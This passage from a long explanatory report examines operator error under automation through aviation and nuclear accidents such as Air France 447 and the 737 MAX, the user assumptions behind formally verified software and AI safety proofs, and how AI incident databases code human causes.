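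Trends depend less than levels on how causes are assigned. Baker and colleagues' pilot share would change if they defined pilot error more broadly, but one person coded all twenty years of their data, so the fall in the rate is less sensitive to the definition he used. A gradual change in the NTSB's own practices could still have affected the trend.

Some errors at the controls are decisive under any scheme for assigning causes. In August 1987 the crew of Northwest Flight 255 tried to take off from Detroit without extending the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. The aircraft crashed and 156 people died. The NTSB found that the crew had not used the checklist that would have caught the omission, and that the warning system meant to alert them had no electrical power. In a speech published by the Flight Safety Foundation, one of the officials involved complained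 about "NTSB Blames Pilots" headlines and said that individuals never act in a vacuum, but acknowledged that their actions do occasionally cause accidents.

In Holloway and Johnson's recoding, the reports in which the NTSB had cited individuals and no organization were concentrated in aviation. Both analysts found nine there, 30 percent of the aviation reports. One analyst found six more in rail and marine accidents, and the other found seven. Neither found any in highway, pipeline or hazardous-materials accidents.

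## How did automation change operator error, and what reduced it?

The crew of Northwest Flight 255 skipped a step, and a working alarm would probably have alerted them. As engineers automated more of the work in cockpits and control rooms, operators had fewer steps they could skip. But they also had to watch the automatic systems and take over when one failed, and people make errors in those tasks too.

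### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of why these tasks are hard. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants. She observed that designers may automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable. But designers make errors too, and they leave operators the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Operators can end up with an arbitrary set of tasks that were not chosen to suit people's abilities.

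Automation still leaves operators the job of taking over in an emergency. An experienced operator changes a process with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct back and forth. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may perform like a beginner. Taking over also requires more skill than routine control, because something has usually gone wrong.

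An operator who takes over from an automatic system also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who controlled a process by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

The operator's other job is to monitor the system. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Companies also install computers to make certain decisions better and faster than people can, so operators cannot check those decisions as they happen.

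Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice. She suggested a period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She argued that a process that can go wrong within seconds, as in some reactors, needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, since a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late to correct.

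This argument is about how well people perform when they have to step in, which is only half of what determines the accident rate. If *n* is the number of takeovers per flight and *p* is the chance that the pilot fails at one, the rate of accidents from failed takeovers is

*n* × *p*

Suppose that pilots once had to take over on 1 flight in 100 and failed in 1 of every 1,000 takeovers, causing one accident per 100,000 flights. With better automation, they have to take over on only 1 flight in 10,000, but they are out of practice and fail in 1 of every 100 takeovers, causing one accident per million flights. This kind of accident has become ten times rarer even though pilots are ten times more likely to fail when they take over.

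Bainbridge had few measurements, and the experiments she cited had mixed results. In one, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions, and checking the computer added to their work. In another, people did better by hand on a simple control task but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's argument to training, procedures and design. Safety specialists tend to treat variation in what people do as a problem to remove, but few of their usual remedies would work unless people adapted them to circumstances. The American nuclear near misses support this, because the operating crews ended the danger in every one.

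### Misuse, disuse and mode confusion

In 1997 the human factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, for example by not checking an autopilot. Disuse is ignoring or switching off automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without regard for the people who have to work with the automation. Misuse in this sense involves no intent to harm. It overlaps with automation bias, which also appears in experiments with AI.

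Disuse can be a reasonable response to false alarms. Suppose a dangerous condition occurs on 1 flight in 10,000, and a warning system detects 99 percent of those cases but also sounds on 1 percent of safe flights. In a million flights, it will sound on 99 dangerous flights and 9,999 safe ones. Only about 1 warning in 100 is real, so a crew that assumes the next one is false will nearly always be right.

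Mode confusion means acting as if an automated system were in a different state from its actual one. On April 26, 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 was landing at Nagoya, Japan, when the co-pilot accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which adjusted the tail to raise the nose while the co-pilot kept pushing the nose down to land. The aircraft eventually pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

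After Nagoya, the FAA and European regulators studied the main types of automated airliner, and the FAA published the results in *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996). Pilots often told the team that automation had surprised them, and a common question was "What is it doing now?" Pilots disagreed about whether to switch the automation off in an unusual situation. The team heard concerns about keeping track of modes for every aircraft type it examined. According to Learmount, the study also criticized ineffective training and a lack of regulatory guidance for cockpit design.

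Highly automated airliners generally had a better safety record than the generation before them, and the team did not conclude that automation had made flying more dangerous. It blamed the remaining weaknesses on the aviation system as a whole, including designers and regulators who gave too little attention to how people perform. The team made 51 recommendations, according to Hansard (1997), the record of the British Parliament. One was that investigators should look into the design, training and procedures behind any human error, whether a pilot, mechanic or controller had made it.

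Ten years later, regulators and the industry acknowledged that cockpit design and training had improved, and they began a new study (Flight Safety Foundation, 2006). The Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) found that mode confusion still occurred, that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and hesitated to intervene, and that some had weak manual flying skills. It also found that pilots frequently dealt with malfunctions and other hazards that the designers had not fully covered, and that safety depended on their doing so.

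### Air France 447

On May 31, 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people aboard. The main account of the crash is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency. Its investigators had the flight recorders, which were recovered from the Atlantic seabed 23 months after the crash.

At about 2:02 a.m. Universal Time, the captain left the cockpit to rest, which was normal on a flight of that length. He left two co-pilots in charge without clearly saying, in front of both, who would replace him. The pilot flying had 2,936 hours of experience, and the pilot monitoring had 6,547. They were about to cross a belt of storms near the equator, and at about 2:08 they turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid bad weather on the radar.

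At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the computers were getting inconsistent speeds. The flight controls also switched from "normal law", in which computers keep the aircraft from stalling, to a form of "alternate law", in which they do not. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when the angle at which it meets the air (the angle of attack) is too steep.

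The pilot flying said he had the controls. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he made large corrections while pulling the nose up. Within seconds a stall warning sounded briefly. The nose rose to 11 degrees, and the aircraft began a steep climb, losing speed. It was already near the highest altitude at which it could fly safely.

At 2:10:16 the monitoring pilot said, "we've lost the speeds". He read out the fault messages on the central display, which listed only consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and did not identify the speed readings as the source. He then noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. By 2:10:50 the nose had come down to about 6 degrees above the horizon, and the angle of attack was a little under 5 degrees. The speed on the left-hand display was correct again after 29 seconds. The aircraft had not stalled, and the monitoring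 pilot began calling the captain.

The stall warning started again at 2:10:51 and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying set full thrust and pulled the nose up, although a pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. Neither pilot mentioned the warning. At 2:11:37 the monitoring pilot took control, but the other pilot took it back almost immediately without saying so.

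When the captain returned at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, with an angle of attack of more than 40 degrees. The stall warning then stopped because the measured speeds had dropped below 60 knots, where the system treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and could not trigger the warning. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, he responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped again.

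At 2:13:32 the pilot flying said they were about to reach 10,000 feet. Soon afterward both co-pilots were moving their controls at the same time. Ground-proximity warnings began at 2:14:17, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone aboard. The crash came four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, although the original fault in the speed displays had lasted about one minute.

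Much of this matches Bainbridge's account. Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable speed readings there. They had practiced stalls in a simulator at low altitude, knowing that a stall was coming. When the autopilot disconnected, they had to take over in cloud at night, and the display showed them the effects of the fault but not its cause.

Mode confusion and disuse may both have played a part. BEA thought the pilot flying might not have realized that the stall protection was gone, and might have shared a common belief that this aircraft could not stall. He may also have thought they were flying too fast. The flight director, guidance bars that show a pilot where to point the nose, had disappeared and come back in a mode that called for a climb. Crews in earlier incidents with blocked probes had usually doubted the stall warning as well.

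Still, those earlier crews had kept their aircraft close to the intended path, even though none had performed the emergency maneuver for unreliable speed. The blocked probes alone do not explain the crash. The pilot also pulled up, an active error that other pilots had not made to the same degree. The manufacturer, the airline and the regulators had taken the earlier good outcomes as a sign that crews could manage the problem, and had concentrated on replacing the probes. Air France modified its first aircraft two days before the accident.

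### Flying into the ground and losing control

Air France 447 was a loss of control accident, the most common type of fatal airliner accident over the past 20 years. Airbus uses this category for accidents in which the crew loses control in flight and a system failure is not the main cause. In another category, controlled flight into terrain, the crew still has control when the aircraft hits the ground, water or an obstacle, but typically does not know where they are or how high the ground is. Not every accident in these categories is due to pilot error, but their rates come closer to measuring it than the total accident rate does.

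Early terrain warning systems, which US airlines began installing in the 1970s, relied mainly on a radio altimeter that measures the distance to the ground below. They warned of a fast descent or rapidly rising ground but could not detect a mountain ahead. In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia. The crew entered one letter to select a nearby radio beacon, but the navigation computer selected a different one near Bogotá. The aircraft turned toward the mountains in the dark. The warning sounded about 12 seconds before impact. The crew pulled up, but the speed brakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft descend, were still extended.

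Newer systems compare the aircraft's position, height and path with a stored terrain map, and can warn the crew up to about a minute ahead. The pilots still have to pull up, but they have time to do it and a display that shows the high ground. Airbus reports that the share of flights with this equipment and a computer that manages navigation rose from 68 to 99 percent over 20 years. Over the same period, the rate of fatal terrain accidents fell by 94 percent.

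Flight-envelope protection takes some decisions away from the pilot. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. If a pilot pulls fully back, the computers raise the nose only until the wing reaches a set angle of attack below the stall. They also limit bank, pitch and speed. The pilot can therefore make an abrupt escape maneuver without judging where the limit is. The protection depends on working sensors, as Air France 447 showed.

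Airbus divides jets into four generations. The third, from 1980, has electronic displays and computerized navigation, and the fourth, from 1988, adds fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection. These are its average rates of fatal accidents per million flights for the ten years to 2025:

| | Third generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| All fatal accidents | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Loss of control | 0.06 | 0.00 |
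| Controlled flight into terrain | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Loss of control accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.10 difference between the two totals. Over a longer period, the fatal loss-of-control rate is 91 percent lower for fourth-generation jets than for third-generation ones. Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* reports an 89 percent reduction in hull losses from loss of control. It does not give the period, which must be longer than ten years because the fourth generation had no such hull losses in the last decade. For fatal terrain accidents, the large reduction came one generation earlier, with a third-generation rate 87 percent lower than the second-generation rate.

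Airbus stands to benefit from these comparisons. It introduced the fourth generation with its A320, and its aircraft made 79 percent of fourth-generation flights in 2025. It also chose which aircraft to put in each generation, and it puts the Boeing 737 MAX, a recent model that had two fatal crashes, in the third.

Fourth-generation jets also differ from older ones in ways unrelated to envelope protection. They tend to be newer, and they may fly to better-equipped airports for richer airlines with better training and maintenance. Comparing generations over the same ten years removes some of the effect of changing rules and training, but not the differences between airlines. The comparison between the second and third generations is weaker because second-generation jets did much of their flying before modern training and air traffic control.

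Runway accidents give a rough idea of how much these other differences could matter. The rate of fatal accidents in which aircraft run off a runway is 60 percent lower in the fourth generation than in the third, and stall protection does little to prevent that kind of accident. If everything except envelope protection had also cut loss-of-control accidents by 60 percent, 40 of every 100 would have remained. The actual reduction of 91 percent leaves 9, so envelope protection would have prevented 31 of those 40, or about 78 percent. The true effect could be larger or smaller, but better airlines alone are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

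### Training crews and rewriting procedures

Airlines changed how crews work together over the same decades. In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was concentrating on a landing-gear problem. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel but had not made him understand how urgent it was. Ten people died. Airlines then developed crew resource management, which trains captains to ask for information and junior crew members to speak up. It became standard in the 1980s.

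The evidence that training crews to cooperate works is mixed. Baker and colleagues found that cooperation had improved, but Wiegmann and Shappell saw little overall effect on crew errors. The pilots of Air France 447 had received such training, but it had not covered two co-pilots flying without a captain. The BEA recommended regular practice in recovering from stalls, including at high altitude. American regulators later required airlines to provide stall training in simulators, and manufacturers agreed on a recovery procedure that begins with lowering the nose rather than adding thrust.

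The nuclear industry had made a similar change after Three Mile Island. The operators there had worked from procedures written for particular accidents, so they had to diagnose the accident before they could choose the right procedure, and they got the diagnosis wrong. Their training simulator had not been programmed to reproduce the conditions they faced.

The newer, symptom-based procedures begin with measurements such as the temperature and pressure of the cooling water. Operators first keep the core covered and cooled, and can work out the cause of the problem later. American plants also acquired simulators of their own control rooms, where crews rehearse accidents involving several failures at once. In 2012, BEA described the same weakness in aviation. Emergency planning assumed that a crew would diagnose a fault quickly enough to find the right procedure, but the crew of Air France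 447 never did.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's count of significant events fell from about 2.4 per reactor in 1985 to about 0.1 in 1997. The count includes equipment failures, and plants also improved their maintenance and shared more information about faults during those years, so the figures do not show how much of the decline came from the simulators or the new procedures.

In both industries, the improvements came from changing how people and machines shared the work. The terrain map gave pilots time to act on a warning, and the new nuclear procedures let operators protect the core before they understood the accident. Envelope protection limited pilots' actions the most, but it also required airlines to train pilots for the rare flights when it switched off. Air France had not trained the two co-pilots for this at the altitude where they needed it.

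## What does a proof about a component assume about its users?

Flight-envelope protection keeps an aircraft from stalling on the condition that its sensors work. A component proof is conditional in the same way. In symbols:

*A* → *S*

Here *A* is the list of assumptions about the component's environment, *S* is the specification, and the arrow means that *S* holds whenever *A* does. If an assumption in *A* is false, the proof is still valid, but it no longer guarantees that the component meets *S*. The chance that the component violates its specification is therefore at most the chance that an assumption fails.

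The people who use a component are part of its environment. With an infusion pump whose software provably stays within its programmed limit, the nurse types in a dose, which is an input. The hospital's pharmacists load a table of maximum doses, which is configuration, and managers decide which staff may override the maximum, which sets permissions. The nurse also has to interpret the output, for example by knowing whether the number on the screen means milligrams or milliliters per hour. An error at any of these points can harm a patient while the software still meets its specification.

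### The assumptions behind seL4

A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can reach which memory and devices. seL4 is a small kernel whose developers proved that its code follows a precise specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proofs' conditions, nearly all of which concern the machine. The hardware must work correctly, and about 340 lines of handwritten assembly code (for one type of processor) and 1,200 lines of startup code must be correct. Devices that write directly to memory must be absent or behave properly. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover timing channels, through which a program can infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

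The developers see this list as an advantage because reviewers can focus on a few short items instead of many thousands of lines of code. They also say that things may still fail "when assumptions connect to reality" and that engineers have to check those assumptions by other means.

The list does not mention users, but the security properties depend on them. The kernel provably stops any program from reading or writing data without authority, but a person decides which programs have authority. According to seL4's file of known caveats, the security proofs depend on the correct configuration of the system. If an engineer building a hospital's network accidentally gives the visitors' internet service access to patient records, the kernel will work as proved and allow that access.

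The engineer could also choose a processor or setting that the proofs do not cover, since not every property holds on every platform. The seL4 project warns that users may expect behavior that the proved properties do not include.

### Bugs in systems that developers had proved correct

Many online services keep copies of the same data on several computers so that the service survives if one crashes. The protocols the computers use to agree on the data are notoriously hard to program. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three such systems that had machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, tested it with lost and duplicated messages, and found 16 bugs.

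None of the 16 bugs was in a protocol, although the researchers had searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the mostly unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the clients. Three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications.

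Client input triggered two of the shim bugs. Verdi used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not check whether a client's text contained them, so a client could send one command that the server carried out as several. An attacker could exploit this, but an innocent user who pasted text with a line break might also crash the server. In Chapar, a message too large for one network packet failed to send and left its first part in a buffer. That fragment could join a later message, and other servers would then store data that no client had sent.

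IronFleet had a subtler bug in its specification, which did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The program did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable that feature, it still passed verification. A payment service built on such a program could charge a customer twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that the property they had proved, as they understood it, did not include this requirement. They added a comment to the code. Two groups of experts expected different things from the same specification, so an ordinary user could easily misjudge what it covers.

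The three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few to give reliable proportions. But IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts and no shim bugs, which suggests that developers can include more of the interface in the proof. They could prove, for instance, that a server reads every message exactly as the client sent it, but they could not prove that the client meant to send it.

### Accidents in which every component works

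Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that reliability and safety are different properties. A system can have an accident even when every component meets its specification, because the danger lies in how the components interact.

One of her examples comes from a chemical plant where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water. The engineers had told the programmers that if anything went wrong, the computer should leave its settings alone and sound an alarm. The computer had just added catalyst and was only beginning to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and held the water at its low flow, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. The software met its specification, so proving that it did would not have prevented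 the accident. This agrees with HSE's finding that specification was the largest source of failures in control systems.

A defender of proofs can answer that someone should have written a better specification, such as "the reactor never overheats", and proved the whole plant against that. This is a fair reply for a plant made of pumps, valves and software, if somebody thinks of the right requirement. It is weaker when people are part of the system, because a pilot or a nurse has no specification in the engineer's sense. The nearest equivalent is a written procedure, and nobody can prove that a person will follow it.

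Leveson's own remedy is a method of hazard analysis that treats both people and software as controllers. For each action a controller can take, analysts ask what would happen if it were not taken, were taken when it should not be, came too early or too late, or stopped too soon. The method gives designers a list of dangerous situations to prevent, without assuming that the person will act correctly.

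### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed a steep angle of attack. Pilots could stop or reverse it with switches on the control wheel, but it acted again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a steep angle.

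According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Boeing based the rating on the assumption, permitted by FAA guidance, that pilots would readily recognize the unwanted movement, act immediately to counter it, and follow the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes switching off the electric motor that moves it. More severe ratings bring stricter safety requirements, so the assumed pilot response helped to determine how safe the equipment had to be.

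Like a mathematical proof, the analysis had a conditional conclusion: if pilots respond promptly and correctly, an unwanted MCAS activation is no worse than "major". Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would have. Its engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the activation, so the test pilots did not get the other warnings such a fault would set off.

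On three flights in 2018 and 2019, crews had to deal with several effects of a faulty sensor at once. The left angle-of-attack sensor read far too high, so the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed. After the flaps came up, the nose began to go down.

On the first of these flights, operated by Lion Air, the captain noticed the automatic movement and switched off the stabilizer motor. He switched it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew landed safely. On the aircraft's next flight, on October 29, 2018, a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes with the switches on the control wheel but did not fully counter the last few movements. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

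On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently did switch off the motor, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was still out of balance and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. The flight data indicate that the motor was on again about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and 157 people died.

The NTSB found that the crews responded differently on each of the three flights and that none of the responses matched Boeing's assumptions. Its chairman, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, described a gap between those assumptions and the experience of crews who faced several alarms at once. The board asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert a fault might set off, and to develop tools for testing assumptions about pilots. A joint FAA and industry study had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating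 the probability of human error with a particular design.

A sensor failed on each flight, but MCAS did what its designers had specified for that sensor reading. A proof that the code matched the specification would not have shown whether the assumption about pilots was correct.

### The effect of a proof on total risk

Suppose that a component fails and causes harm once in 1,000 uses, and that users make a harmful error that nobody catches, also once in 1,000 uses. If the two are independent, the total risk is

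1 − (1 − 0.001)² = 0.001999

or about 2 in 1,000. Engineers then prove the component correct. Some risk remains, because an assumption about the hardware may fail, so say that the component now causes harm once in a million uses. The total risk falls to about 1.001 in 1,000, which is roughly half of what it was. The users' share of the risk rises from 50 percent to

0.001 / 0.001001 = 99.9 percent

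although they make exactly as many errors as before.

If component failures and user errors always happened together instead, perhaps because both occurred only in the most difficult cases, the total risk would have been 1 in 1,000 even before the proof. The proof would then prevent almost no harm, because the user errors would still cause it.

The calculation also takes for granted that the proof does not change how often users cause harm. That could fail in either direction. Users may check a reliable component less carefully. On the other hand, some user errors are possible only after the component has misbehaved, as with the pilots' responses to MCAS, and a better component makes those rarer. The table gives invented rates of harm per million uses:

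| | Component | Users | Total | User share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proof | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| After, user errors unchanged | 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 99.9% |
| After, users check less and err twice as often | 1 | 2,000 | 2,001 | 99.95% |
| After, if 4 in 10 user errors had needed a component fault | 1 | 600 | 601 | 99.8% |

The last three rows differ more than threefold in total risk, and if users err twice as often, the proof has achieved nothing.

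### Proofs that include the operator

Engineers can include some user behavior in the proof by describing it formally. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2013) review this work in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*. An analyst writes models of the machine and of the operator's task, such as "select the drug, enter the dose, confirm, start". A program called a model checker then explores every sequence of events the models allow, and either finds one that leads to a dangerous state or shows that none exists.

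In earlier work, the same three researchers also had the task model generate errors by leaving out an action from the correct task, jumping ahead, repeating an action or inserting an unrelated one. When they tried this on a model of a radiation therapy machine, the model checker found an operator error that could lead to a dangerous treatment, and they changed the design so that the error could no longer lead to one. In that part of the system, the proof no longer assumed that the operator performed the task perfectly.

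The analyst has to limit how many errors the proof considers, because the number of combinations grows quickly. In a task with ten steps, where any step can go wrong in four ways, there are 40 ways to make one error, 720 ways to make two and 7,680 ways to make three. A design that is safe against any two errors might be unsafe against three.

Other models represent what the operator believes. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, compared a model of an airliner's autopilot with a simplified model of how a pilot might think it worked. A model checker found a sequence of events in which the two models differed on whether the aircraft would level off at the chosen altitude. Researchers had already seen this mode confusion among pilots in a simulator.

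These methods work best for slips and lapses in tasks with a fixed set of steps. They do not cover a doctor who performs every step correctly for the wrong diagnosis, because the model does not include the patient's actual illness. They also show that an error could cause harm but not how often it would, so analysts still need human error probabilities, which are uncertain estimates.

### Checking what customers allow

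Amazon uses proofs to check for one kind of user error, the mistaken permission. Customers of its cloud service write access policies, which are rules about who may do what with which data. A mistake in one can expose a company's files to the whole internet. Amazon's tool Zelkova, which its engineers described in 2018, translates a policy into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that looks for a case that makes the formula true. By 2022, Amazon reported about a billion solver queries a day.

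Suppose that a policy lets finance staff read a set of reports, and an administrator rewrites it. To find out whether the new policy allows anything that the old one forbade, the solver looks for a request *r* such that

new policy allows *r*, and old policy does not allow *r*

A solver can search for a request that the new policy allows and the old one denies. If none exists, the new policy is provably no more permissive. If an administrator changed "finance employees" to "employees", the solver might return a request from someone in marketing. A test would catch this mistake only if somebody thought to try a marketing account.

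The seL4 proofs take the configuration as given, whereas Amazon's tool examines it. But the administrator still has to say what the policy should forbid, or look at the marketing request and decide whether it is a mistake. Some requirements are the same for nearly everyone, such as keeping private files off the public internet, and Amazon can check those without asking. Only the customer knows whether a particular employee needs a particular file.

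In December 2025, Amazon announced similar controls for AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling other software. The customer writes rules, or describes them in English for a language model to translate, and a gateway outside the agent checks the agent's calls against them. A rule might limit a customer-service agent to refunds of 500 dollars or less. Automated checks warn the customer about rules that allow too much, allow too little or can never apply. The refund limit holds however badly the agent reasons, as long as all its calls go through the gateway.

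Such a rule would not stop a $400 refund to the wrong person, and it has no effect if the customer never writes it. Mistakes in permissions are a realistic risk, since Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls for an outage involving its AI coding tool Kiro.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a three-part approach to guaranteeing the safety of AI systems themselves. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm.

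The world model will often have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues, who support the proposal, doubt that anyone could build a model of human behavior that is both highly accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviors for each person instead of a prediction, and requiring the verifier to show that the system is safe for every behavior in the set.

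A proof that an infusion pump never delivers more than a fixed dose could cover every possible sequence of key presses, so it would hold whatever the nurse entered. But the fixed dose would have to be low enough for the most vulnerable patient, so the pump would refuse doses that other patients need. If the engineers limited the proof to sensible key presses, the pump would be more useful, but the proof would depend on the nurse pressing keys sensibly.

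Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for what an imperfect world model costs. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification over *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If one in 1,000 interactions includes user behavior that the proof's model excludes, the proof guarantees only about a 50 percent chance of avoiding harm over 700 interactions. The true probability could be much higher, because most surprising behavior does no harm, but the proof doesn't show how much higher.

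Specifications can also be hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the situation, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that a developer cannot know what the recipient will do with an answer. The recipient might post it online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so it is unclear whose mind the world model would have to represent.

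Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, argued in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that formal verification moves the problem rather than solving it, because developers then have to convince others that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spend the time working directly through what could go wrong.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argued in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be imprecise as long as it never excludes something that could really happen, and that every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions but usually leaves them unstated. She conceded that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on the actions of individual people, unless those actions average out over large numbers, and she does not consider it promising for chatbots. She sees better prospects in areas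 such as electrical grids and supply chains.

In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates limit the approach to well-understood, closed domains when discussing its feasibility, but invoke the dangers of today's AI in general when arguing for its importance. Another commenter asked how anyone could write a specification requiring that an AI not exploit human psychology.

Both sides accept that proofs can't yet cover open conversation with individual people. They disagree mainly about how much valuable work AI could do in domains where engineers can state what is safe. A commenter on Dickson's article pointed out that, although proving an arbitrary piece of DNA harmless may be impossible, the advocates had proposed narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. That list is the machine's specification, and any pathogen its writers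 forget is a latent error.

Other assessments fall between these positions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends more research on proofs but states that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying correct behavior are fundamental. Part of the argument is that even simplified versions of the problem of an AI checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Solvers handle many NP-complete problems well in practice, so this result alone is not decisive, but the difficulty of saying what a user would count as harm does not depend on computing power.

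Safeguarded AI, the best-known project on guaranteed safe AI, has since moved toward software. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, runs the program, which at first focused on AI that controls physical systems such as power grids. In an interview with ARIA (2025), the program's director described a broader set of mathematical tools for checking software, hardware and groups of AI agents. In May 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's new plan applied these tools to cybersecurity, a change ARIA attributed to the rapid advance of AI.

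*AI Security Priorities* (2026) also expects AI coding agents to make proofs much easier to produce, and concludes that proofs could secure many vulnerable components but not remove every risk. Easier proofs would reduce software faults first. They would reduce user errors only where someone can write down in advance what users must not be able to do, as in an access policy.

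## What do AI incident records show about authorized users?

If authorized users already cause much of the harm from AI, incident records should contain signs of it. But no agency routinely investigates AI failures the way the NTSB investigates air accidents. Most of the records begin as news stories, which a few organizations collect and sort.

### The three main collections

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it before adding it. New incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to the consultancy RockCyber, which cites Stanford University's annual AI Index.

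The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that only classifies incidents already in the database. *How is AI harming us?*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, explains that a language model reads the database's reports on 1,600 incidents and classifies each incident by risk, cause and severity.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software from the start to compile its incident records. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service supplies about 1,000 AI-related events a day, and language models sort them into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly cause harm) and unrelated events. About 10 a day qualify as incidents or hazards, although the same document elsewhere gives 30.

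The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,000 entries at the start of October 2026. Many are not accidents. Entries for September 29 include a forecast that 11 million American workers might have to change occupations and a demonstration in which an unmanned combat jet beat human pilots in simulations.

### How the classifiers code cause and intent

MIT's scheme has a field for the "entity" that the reports present as the main cause, which can be AI, human or other. "Human" covers choosing poor training data, designing a system maliciously and using one improperly, so a developer, an attacker and an authorized user all get the same code. Another field records intent, meaning whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing some goal. The AI Incident Database showed these codes for 988 incidents in July 2026:

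| | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause: AI | 699 | 71% |
| Main cause: human | 281 | 28% |
| Main cause: other | 8 | 1% |
| Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| Intentional | 416 | 42% |
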